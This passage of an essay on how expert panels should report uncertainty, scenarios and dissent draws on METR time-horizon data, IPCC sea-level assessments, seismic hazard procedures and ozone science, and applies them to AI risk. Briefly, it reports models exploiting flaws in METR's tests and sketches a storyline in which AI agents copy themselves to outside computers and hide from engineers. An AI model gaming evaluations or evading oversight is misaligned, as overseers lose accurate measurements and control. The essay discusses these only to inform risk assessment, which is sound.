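The measurements themselves are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a plausible error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 gives about 17 hours, which is still above all four scenarios.

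Cheating is a bigger problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test. According to Metavert, the horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal proportional increases in the horizon do not represent equal progress, since going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

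METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. AI did much worse on work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

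Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons are far shorter on the companies' real work. At an 80% success rate, Naam's reconstruction of METR's trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). METR acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work. The comparison is a good reason not to read a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's job, but it does not show that the growth in the horizon is illusory.

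The early signs are mixed. The horizon is still growing, so there is no sign of a stall, and doubling times have not lengthened, as they would in a slowdown. But in the "slows" pathway, skills learned on problems with checkable answers also fail to carry over to other work, and the results on judgement partly fit that. The main sign of acceleration is AI speeding up AI research. Newsroom America describes a METR study from November suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the published version is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot check it.

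The OECD's "Progress stalls" scenario is no longer possible as written, because the best systems of 2026 are well ahead of those of 2025. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could also advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. That remains possible, but a government would then face systems with a horizon at least nine times as long as the one the OECD describes, and should plan for such systems.

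None of the four scenarios fits events very well, because they mainly vary the speed of progress and assume that different abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. The OECD team also wrote eight variants with more uneven abilities, of which the closest may be "AI as a narrow tool", where AI gets better at coding and mathematics but not much else. Unlike today's systems, however, AI in that variant cannot sustain long tasks. An assessor revising the range should add a scenario in which AI can sustain long tasks but has poor judgement.

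### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. It used them in its 2001 assessment to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. In *Nature* that May, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers could not judge how serious the threat was without knowing whether 5.8°C was likely or remote. He argued that if the experts gave no probabilities, users would make up their own, and would probably do it worse.

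The warming levels in the range are not all equally likely, though those users might assume they are. Each number on a fair die is equally likely, but when two dice are rolled, a total of 7 is six times as likely as a total of 12. Similarly, even if every emissions scenario and every estimate of the climate's sensitivity were equally likely, 5.8°C would require the highest of both, while many combinations would lead to warming near the middle of the range.

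Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in July. They wrote that scientists get probabilities from repeated observations, and that nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. They added that social and economic trends depend on one another, so analysts cannot combine them at will. For example, low fertility does not go with high infant mortality. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace honest uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

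Their first argument is too broad, because it would rule out a degree of belief in any one-off event. The second shows that the probabilities are hard to estimate, because each must be conditional on the others, but not that they are meaningless. Their fear about spurious expertise is harder to dismiss, because forecasters' short-term accuracy is a poor predictor of their views on long-term risks. But Schneider was right about what users would do. That same month, a paper by Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper in *Science* treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and derived a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C.

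The argument resumed over RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. It had no official probability, but many researchers called it "business as usual", which sounds like a forecast. In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked them to stop, pointing out that RCP8.5 generally requires a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and that existing policies put the world on course for about 3°C of warming, not the pathway's nearly 5°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that RCP8.5 had matched cumulative emissions since 2005 to within 1% and was still the best guide to mid-century.

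Both sides were partly right, because the pathways differ much less by 2050 than by 2100. RCP8.5 was also a reasonable choice for studying the effects of very high emissions, but it was a mistake to present the result as what would happen without new policies. An assessment body that refuses to give probabilities should therefore still say which scenarios it considers unlikely, and avoid names that imply a forecast, as "Progress continues" might.

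### Storylines for unlikely but severe outcomes

A range of scenarios can leave out the worst cases. The IPCC's 2021 report covered some of these with storylines. A storyline is a physically consistent chain of events that scientists trace without first estimating its probability.

Sea level is the clearest example. With very high emissions, the IPCC's likely range (a probability of at least 66%) for the rise by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. That range leaves out some ways in which ice sheets might collapse, because scientists understand them too poorly. The IPCC therefore describes separately how Antarctic ice shelves could break up early, how the ice behind them could become unstable, and how Greenland could lose ice faster than expected. It concludes that it cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100.

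The designers of a flood barrier for a large city should probably consider the storyline, although someone building a beach car park can ignore it. The designers can check whether the barrier could be raised later without knowing the storyline's probability, and they can monitor the ice shelves in the meantime.

A panel on AI could write a storyline that begins with the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and describes what else would have had to go wrong for people to lose control permanently. The AI agents might have needed to copy themselves to outside computers, pay for those computers, and stay hidden while engineers searched. The panel could show which safeguards would interrupt this sequence without estimating how likely it is.

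### Choosing a policy without probabilities

Suppose a government can choose light rules, staged rules that tighten when tests find dangerous capabilities, or strict licensing. The table gives an invented cost for each policy in each scenario. The number in brackets is the policy's regret, which is its cost minus the lowest cost in that scenario.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
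|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 (0) | 4 (0) | 15 (3) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Staged rules | 10 (10) | 10 (6) | 12 (0) | 45 (15) | 15 |
| Strict licensing | 20 (20) | 18 (14) | 15 (3) | 30 (0) | 20 |

The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here it selects staged rules, which are the best policy in only one of the four scenarios but are never far worse than the best policy.

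A minister who wants to maximise expected value needs probabilities for the scenarios, as in the earlier calculation about whether to act or wait. Suppose "accelerates" has a probability of 5% and the other three scenarios share the rest equally. The expected cost is then 11.0 for light rules, 12.4 for staged rules and 18.3 for strict licensing, so the minister would choose light rules. Staged rules have the lowest expected cost once the probability of "accelerates" is above about 7%, and strict licensing does once it is above about 32%.

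These thresholds make disagreement over probabilities matter much less. A panel that can't agree whether the probability is 10% or 25% can still tell the minister that both lead to staged rules. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon compress six years of progress into two. That event is not quite the same as "accelerates", but if it were, both groups should choose staged rules.

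One weakness of the regret rule is that it ignores probability, so it would choose staged rules even if "accelerates" had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Its choice also depends on which scenarios are in the table. Without "accelerates", the largest regrets would be 3, 10 and 20, and it would choose light rules. This gives people who want light rules a reason to dismiss that scenario as unrealistic, and people who want strict rules a reason to add a worse one. An assessment body should settle the list of scenarios before anyone calculates the costs.

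### How a range misleads

Readers tend to treat a middle scenario as the forecast. The IPCC's Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (2000) grouped its scenarios into four families partly because an even number has no middle. That helps only a little, since readers can settle on the middle two. The experts whom the OECD team consulted considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, but the performance they expected in 2030 matched the middle two scenarios, "slows" and "continues". A ministry that planned only for those two would already be behind on software tasks. It is safer to require every policy proposal to state what would happen in the outer scenarios too.

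A range can also be too narrow, as the OECD's was for task length. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called these forecasts much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week falls at the 80th percentile, so the range held up better than Cotra expected. Cotra had raised the median because the recent trend might be faster than the long-run one, and the OECD team could have widened its range for the same reason. Assessors should also set a date for revising the range, and in AI a year is probably too long to wait.

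Vivid detail makes a scenario feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was, followed by the same suspension. The second group's estimate was about three times as high.

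The OECD's "accelerates" scenario includes continual learning, original creative work, fluent social skills and robots that cope with complex surroundings. Achieving all of these by 2030 is less likely than achieving any one of them. A reader who finds the full scenario far-fetched may then dismiss the possibility that AI will do most AI research by 2030, which requires far fewer of these capabilities. Assessors can guard against this error by stating separately which few features of a scenario matter for policy and which are only illustrative.

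## Reporting disagreement instead of forcing a consensus

After the experts have given their estimates and the drafters have chosen their scenarios, the members of an assessment body still have to agree on a text. The easiest text to agree on contains only what everyone accepts. For a harm with no observational record, such a text tends to leave out the worst outcomes, because experts disagree most about those.

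### The missing ice

The IPCC (2007) projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, depending on emissions. The range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", but readers had to notice a column heading to learn this. The models assumed that glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica would keep carrying ice to the sea at their 1993 to 2003 rates. Below the table, the IPCC added that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the flow increased in proportion to warming. It could not exclude larger values, but thought it understood the process too poorly to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

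The IPCC had been more confident in its earlier assessments. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how the IPCC described a large loss of Antarctic ice within a century. It was "unlikely" in 1990, had a "low" likelihood in 1995 and was "very unlikely" in 2001. Then, in early 2002, much of the Larsen B ice shelf broke up within about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Ice-sheet models could reproduce neither change. The IPCC was right to drop "very unlikely" in 2007, but it put nothing in its place in the table.

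Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had focused policymakers on the expected outcome, when they also needed to know about the extremes. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reprints much of the article, including the complaint that the upper bound of projected sea-level rise had fallen since 2001, when it was 88 cm. Scientists seemed to have become more certain while the ice was behaving in ways they had not expected. The West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres.

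In January 2008, Solomon, Alley and colleagues called these statements misleading in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report*, and pointed to the caveats in the 2007 report's summary. Susan Solomon had co-chaired the IPCC group that wrote the report. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) replied in *Response* that readers remember a number in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications around it.

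Later evidence favours Oppenheimer's side on this point. In 2013 the IPCC gave a "likely range" for sea level, meaning a probability of about two in three, and warned that collapsing Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used these figures without help from anyone at the IPCC. Four of the five treated the range as having a 90% probability, and none interpreted it as the IPCC had intended. Four made some allowance for extra Antarctic ice, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as the reason. A minister's staff would probably do worse than the specialists who wrote these assessments.

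It is harder to show that the search for consensus caused the omission. The IPCC said it gave no number because the published literature offered no basis for one. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) attributes the IPCC authors' inability to agree on a projection partly to new observations and partly to how the IPCC selected its writing groups and how those groups worked together. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) suspect that scientists more generally tend toward "erring on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint. An AI panel may not share that tendency, since it could equally attract people who are already alarmed.

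### Asking the ice-sheet experts separately

Experts who cannot agree on a statement can still each give a range. *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) drew on ranges requested from 26 ice-sheet specialists in 2010, of whom 14 replied. Thirteen of them answered again in 2012. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) drew on two-day workshops in the United States and Britain with 22 experts. Both teams weighted the answers with Cooke's model. The table shows the resulting estimates of how much the ice sheets alone would add to sea level by 2100.

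| Source | Warming by 2100 | Median | Central 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2013 | About 4.3°C | 19 cm | 6–35 cm | Not given |
| Bamber and Aspinall, 2013 | About 3.5°C | 29 cm | Not given | 10–84 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | 2°C | 26 cm | 12–53 cm | 3–81 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2019 | 5°C | 51 cm | 22–112 cm | 7–178 cm |

After adjusting for the difference in warming, Bamber and colleagues found that the top of their experts' 66% range was almost three times the IPCC's. When melting mountain glaciers and the expansion of warmer seawater are included, the 95th percentile for sea-level rise under 5°C of warming exceeds 2 metres.

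The experts could be wrong, and Bamber and Aspinall had only four seed questions, too few to tell a well-calibrated expert from a lucky one. But the elicitations recorded things that an agreed text would have lost. The experts became less certain between the two studies, although the science had advanced. They were also asked whether the recent loss of ice was a long-term trend or a natural fluctuation. Their weighted answers gave a 34% probability of a trend in 2010 and 50% in 2012, while equal weights gave about 60% both times. A committee would probably have left the question out. The numbers show that nobody knew the answer, and that the choice of pooling rule determined which way the group appeared to lean.

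Experts can also identify the sources of their uncertainty. In a follow-up, *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (2022), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues reported that melting on Greenland's surface was a dominant uncertainty for this century. For the flow of Antarctic ice, a dominant uncertainty was how far the floating shelves hold back the ice behind them. This information is more useful than a wide range to a government deciding which research to fund.

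### Confidence and likelihood

A probability of 5% can come from thousands of observed cases or from an expert's hunch. The IPCC distinguishes these by rating confidence separately from likelihood. Likelihood is a probability expressed in words, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. Confidence, which runs from very low to very high, depends on how much good evidence there is, how consistent it is and how much experts agree.

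For sea level in 2021, the IPCC went further and kept rival probability distributions separate, presenting them together in a p-box. A p-box covers everything between the lowest and highest of the distributions, so it is narrow when they agree. Suppose one method gives a central 66% range of 0.5 to 0.9 metres and another gives 0.7 to 1.6. The p-box then runs from 0.5 to 1.6 metres, and whichever method is right, there is at least a 66% probability that the true value lies inside it.

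The medium-confidence box includes only processes that the models were thought to represent reasonably well. The low-confidence box adds the 2019 elicitation and a single model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. Under very high emissions, the 83rd percentile is 1.01 metres in the medium-confidence box. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* reports 1.61 metres for the low-confidence box.

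Different users need different parts of the reported range. In its 2018 guidance, California told planners to use the 83rd percentile of the state's own projections if a mistake would do little harm, and an extreme scenario with no probability attached if a mistake would do serious harm. Kopp, who co-wrote the IPCC's 2021 sea-level chapter, told NASA that the chapter's approach was the most effective so far. He was judging his own work, and nobody has yet repeated the check on regional assessments to see whether their authors now read the figures correctly.

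An early draft of Maryland's assessment put well-supported and doubtful projections in similar tables, and some authors worried that readers would trust them equally, a problem any panel will face. The assessors moved the doubtful projections into the text, roughly where the IPCC had put its caveats in 2007. Printing both kinds in one table, with a confidence rating beside each number, seems safer.

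For loss of control over AI, a panel of the five experts from the earlier example could write: "Our estimates range from 0.1% to 40%, with a median of 2%. We have low confidence in all of them, because there are no past cases and we reject one another's models." Readers may take low confidence to mean a low probability, so the panel should add that the true figure could be well above the median.

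### Named minority statements

A range shows that experts disagree but not why. When one or two members reject a main finding, they can give their reasons in a signed statement.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, insisted on adding a personal appendix to its report. He wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. If the commission had printed only what everyone could accept, it might have called the risk "low". In the 110 shuttle flights after Challenger, one more shuttle and its crew were lost. If management's estimate had been right, the chance of losing any shuttle in those flights would have been about 1 in 900.

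Who disagreed and why matter as much as the disagreement itself. In October 2002, a classified US intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that might suit uranium centrifuges. The Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes, and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the programme as a whole; both were right. The public version said only that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so readers could not know that these specialists included the government's own centrifuge experts.

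In a useful minority statement, the dissenting member identifies the sentence they reject, proposes a replacement, gives their reasons and describes what evidence would change their mind. The statement should also be short, or members will use it to write a rival report. The procedures for the first *International AI Safety Report* allow an adviser's dissent to be noted but don't require any of this.

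### How earthquake assessors represent defensible views

Signed dissents work when a few members disagree on a few points. When a whole field is split over many technical questions, assessors need a more systematic procedure, and the best-developed one comes from nuclear safety.

In the 1980s two teams estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the regulator, got much higher average hazards than the industry's research institute, and one ground-motion expert's judgments accounted for much of the difference. The sponsors set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which concluded in 1997 that the main pitfalls in such studies were procedural rather than technical.

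Its central idea is to separate the people who argue for a model from the people who judge it. Under the procedure for important sites:

1. A workshop identifies the questions that affect the result most and the data that bear on them.
2. At a second workshop, "proponents" defend their own models, and "evaluators" question them.
3. The evaluators build a logic tree, in which each branch is a defensible model with a weight.
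4. At a third workshop they see how each branch affects the calculated hazard, defend their choices and revise them.
5. A peer review panel watches the whole process and can object while there is still time to change it.

Evaluators have to represent the "center, body and range" of technically defensible interpretations, regardless of which model they prefer. An evaluator who is also a proponent must set that role aside, in front of colleagues who would notice if they did not.

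Suppose the tree has three models of how often shaking will exceed what a plant can withstand. The first gives 1 in 10,000 a year and has a weight of 60%, the second gives 1 in 2,000 with a weight of 30%, and the third gives 1 in 500 with a weight of 10%. The weighted mean is about 1 in 2,400, and nearly half of it comes from the model with the least weight. Because the tree is published, the plant's owner can see that more research on that model would be more useful than research on the other two.

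The procedure is slow and expensive. The first full study for Switzerland's nuclear plants took about four years, and its range was so wide that the owners paid for a second study to narrow it. The evaluators also decide which models count as defensible, so a biased group could still exclude a view it disliked, though only in front of the view's proponents. For AI, finding evaluators would be the hardest part, since most people who know the subject well have already taken a public position. An assessment body could apply the method to a single question, such as whether monitoring would catch an AI agent trying to escape.

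### Looking for cruxes

Proponents can also work together to find out what they disagree about. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this as "adversarial collaboration". In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year, and in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people.

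They could settle the matter because the data existed. For AI risk, the participants first have to find a crux, a question whose answer would change the minds of people who disagree, and then wait for the answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent about two months reading, debating and proposing questions that would be answered by 2030. Neither group moved much towards the other, and at the end the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried experts and 0.12% among the sceptics.

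One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point on average. The 2026 incident at OpenAI does not settle the question, because people stopped the agents.

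An invented example shows why cruxes achieve so little on this measure. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20%, and would move to 30% after a positive finding or 10% after a negative one. A sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and would move to 1% or 0.05%. The worried expert thinks a positive finding is 50% likely, and the sceptic thinks it is 5% likely. A positive finding would widen the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to 29, while a negative one would halve it. Each expects the other to move closer on average, with the sceptic expecting the worried expert to come down to about 11% and the worried expert expecting the sceptic to rise to only about 0.5%. Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes the sceptic's tenfold increase after a positive finding look trivial, although it could matter a great deal to a minister deciding about a very large harm.

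The study ruled out some explanations for the disagreement. Two months of argument changed little, so the cause wasn't mainly a failure to listen. The groups also had broadly similar expectations for 2030, and both thought it about 90% likely that very powerful AI would exist by 2100. They differed over what would follow, but their estimates for the next thousand years were fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30% probability, and the worried group 40%, to AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly things could go wrong, as the sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and adapts.

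With 22 participants, the study cannot show how common either view is. One group consisted of AI specialists and the other mostly of generalist forecasters, so they differed in more than their opinions. Some of their apparent dispute about AI may be about how much to trust long arguments of any kind. An assessment body could still use the result, because a minister learns more from "We disagree mainly about how fast society would respond" than from "views differ".

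### How the two AI bodies word disagreement

Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". Some experts find it implausible, while others consider even human extinction plausible. The report traces these differences to disagreements about the three conditions in its risk model, so readers can see which conditions are in doubt.

Bengio and colleagues also name the sources of economists' dispute about jobs, such as whether new kinds of work will appear. This is good practice, but for loss of control they don't report how many experts hold each view or how likely each camp thinks it is. They cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that it isn't, but those counts don't show how expert opinion is divided. Geoffrey Hinton, who has often warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Narayanan, who thinks nobody can estimate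 the probability, were both senior advisers. Readers can't tell from the text what either of them thought of the report. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including Bengio.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. Its members describe their *Preliminary Report* as "a broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point. This wording protects members who object to a particular finding, but readers cannot tell whether all 40 members support a finding or several reject it. The executive summary warns that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" but does not mention that experts disagree about how likely this is.

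A text like this can also present a disagreement as a finding. The panel reports that among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, employment fell by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. It takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found no effect on overall employment in either country, alongside studies that found declines among young workers. The contrast may therefore be between young workers and everyone else rather than between America and Denmark.

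The panel could improve on this with little effort by having each member mark every main finding as "agree", "agree with reservations" or "disagree", and printing the totals. Governments ought to know if, for example, the members were split 22 to 18 on loss of control. Printing the totals would also partly meet the British delegate's request that the members publish how they handle differences of opinion.

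### The danger of giving every view equal standing

Publishing dissent can do great harm. In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, appointed an AIDS panel that included both mainstream scientists and people who denied that HIV causes the disease. Its report the following year set out the two camps' recommendations side by side, which made a refuted theory look like one half of a scientific debate. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the government's delay in providing antiretroviral drugs led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, though the panel did not cause all of them.

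Companies can also pay for dissent, as the tobacco industry did. Peck (2007), in *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, asked Oppenheimer whether opponents of climate policy would exploit any uncertainty that the IPCC admitted. Oppenheimer fully expected them to, but thought the subject was mature enough to justify the risk. He also worried that scientists would leave a process that forced them to conform.

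That answer works less well for AI. By 2007 climate scientists had established that people were warming the planet, and a dispute about ice sheets didn't threaten that conclusion. Researchers have established nothing comparable about loss of control, so a published dissent may seem to undermine the whole assessment. But this also means there is no consensus to protect. A panel that claimed one would be misreporting the state of the field, and critics could easily discredit it by talking to a few of its members.

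The South African panel erred by presenting the two camps as equals when the evidence overwhelmingly supported one. An assessment body can avoid this error by reporting how many members hold each view and how strong the evidence is for each, provided that readers take notice.

### What readers do with uncertainty and dissent

Experiments suggest that readers cope well with numerical uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with more than 5,000 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Adding a numerical range to a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, reduced trust only slightly. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. In a study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people read the IPCC's verbal likelihood terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and that printing the numbers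 beside the words helped.

Howe and colleagues (2019) tested this with predictions of sea level. Americans who read a prediction with both a best and a worst case trusted the scientists more than those who read a single figure. The gain disappeared when participants also read that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. A panel on loss of control has to admit something similar, so it should probably accept some loss of trust in order to be honest.

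Disagreement between experts is harder to communicate than a range. In a 2020 review, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that stating a margin of error usually did not harm readers' trust or beliefs and sometimes helped, while reports of scientists disagreeing tended to harm them. Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how many economists took each side of various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one economist on each side perceived less agreement than those who saw only the numbers, even when nearly all the economists were on one side.

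If a panel reports the vote and then gives each camp a paragraph, readers will partly lose sight of how many members hold each view. The panel would do better to give the count and the reasons in the main text and put a small minority's full statement in an appendix.

Most of these participants were members of the public, but Valentina Bosetti and colleagues (2017) tested policymakers at the Paris climate conference. The policymakers gave projections of warming less weight than their own prior beliefs. They revised those beliefs more when they saw each model's result as well as the overall range. The added detail made no such difference to MBA students. This experiment is the most relevant to an assessment body, and it supports printing the individual estimates.

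### Which minorities deserve space

An assessment body still has to decide which dissenting views to report. It can ask whether the dissenters have relevant expertise, give their reasons, have faced criticism and have declared their interests.

A scientist who dissents may not have expertise relevant to the dispute. The Oregon Petition, which rejects the case for limiting greenhouse gases, has more than 31,000 signatures from Americans with science degrees, but by its organisers' count only 39 signatories are climatologists. Relevant expertise is harder to define for AI. Someone who trains AI models knows about their capabilities, but may know little about how governments behave in an emergency. The panel should judge whether dissenters have expertise in the step of the risk model they dispute.

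The reasons have to be specific enough for someone to check. For example, "monitoring will catch an escaping agent, because the agent would need computers that somebody bills for" can be tested, but "AI is just a tool" is too vague.

The South African dissenters failed the test of criticism. Their best-known scientist, Peter Duesberg, was an eminent virologist who gave detailed arguments, so he would have passed the tests of expertise and reasons. But by 1995 a study of British haemophiliacs had found that those infected with HIV were dying at about ten times the rate of those who weren't, and Duesberg had no adequate answer. A minority should lose its place when it keeps repeating an argument that others have refuted, but not just because it is unpopular.

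Having an interest in the answer is a reason to examine someone's view more closely, but not to exclude it. An engineer at an AI company may own shares whose value depends on the answer, and a campaigner may have donors whose support depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor have written a book criticising exaggerated claims about AI, so their reputation is at stake, but that interest is public. They would also pass the other tests, since they work on AI, set out their premises and have drawn published replies. A panel that reported only the median forecast of extinction and left out their objection would omit a credible minority view.

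None of these tests can show that a minority is right. It helps if the dissenters also predict something others can check. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned of a "threat of disaster" from West Antarctica. He argued that its ice survives only because floating shelves hold it back, and that warming could destroy the shelves. He named the break-up of shelves along the Antarctic Peninsula as an early warning sign, and one of them, Larsen B, collapsed in 2002.

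## Ozone: an assessment that began before the damage was measured

In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs, the gases in spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Evidence of serious damage appeared 11 years later, compared with 24 years for Mercer's warning sign, but in a place no assessment had predicted. During those 11 years, US and international panels assessed the risk repeatedly, relying mostly on laboratory chemistry and computer models.

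### A mechanism without a measurement

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were widely used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because they react with almost nothing. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked where CFCs ended up.

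They reasoned that CFCs would survive for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), then loses it to a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine emerges unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Some of these steps already had good evidence. Manufacturers knew how much CFC they produced, and chemists had measured the speed of the chlorine reactions in the laboratory. The British scientist James Lovelock had measured one of the main CFCs over the Atlantic and found about as much in the air as industry had ever released, so nothing was removing it quickly. By 1976 researchers had also found CFCs and chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere.

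Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. In a 1981 paper on the UN Environment Programme's website, three groups estimated the change in total ozone from 1970 to 1979 as +0.8%, +1.7% and +1.0%. Their margins of error were 1.2 to 2 percentage points, so all three results were compatible with no change, and none was compatible with a loss of 1% or more. One of the groups worked for DuPont, the largest CFC producer, but the other two were at universities and got similar results.

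The absence of a loss, though reassuring at first sight, was not evidence against the theory. The same paper cites calculations in which the theory, with the effects of carbon dioxide and aircraft included, predicted no significant change until after 2000.

### Four estimates in eight years

Molina and Rowland first predicted an ozone loss of 7–13% over the next century, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical article in *Reason* magazine. The US National Academy of Sciences then produced a series of estimates of the eventual loss if CFC emissions stayed constant until the atmosphere reached a balance, which would take a century or more.

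| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss | Range | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | 2–20% | First full assessment, after chemists realised that chlorine nitrate could store chlorine |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 5–28% | One reaction turned out to be about 40 times faster than chemists had thought |
| 1982 | No single figure | 5–9% | New reaction rates implied less of the molecule that frees stored chlorine |
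| 1984 | No single figure | 2–4% | Further revisions in the same direction |

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the 1979 panel expected half the loss within 30 years, while a British government report doubted the significance of such estimates. Two years later, *Ozone Depletion* (Science News, 1982) carried the headline "Estimates Halved".

The estimates swung because most stratospheric chlorine is held, at any given moment, in two "reservoir" compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. Suppose a new measurement raises the estimated share of active chlorine from 2% to 4%. The reservoirs still hold 96% of the chlorine, but the estimated rate of ozone destruction roughly doubles.

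A molecule called hydroxyl (OH) frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. In 1977 chemists found that a reaction producing hydroxyl was much faster than they had believed, and the predicted ozone loss rose. In the early 1980s they found that reactions removing hydroxyl were also faster than they had believed, and the prediction fell. Each revision was good science and made the reaction rates in the model more accurate.

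The ranges are more instructive than the central estimates. The 1976 range contains every later estimate. The 1979 range was meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value, which leaves about one chance in 40 of a loss below 5%, yet five years later the Academy's whole range was below 5%. The last two ranges are narrow because they show only how much the models differed, and the models shared most of their chemistry. All four ranges depended on the list of reactions being complete, which is the kind of assumption assessors should doubt when they apply the flawed-argument formula.

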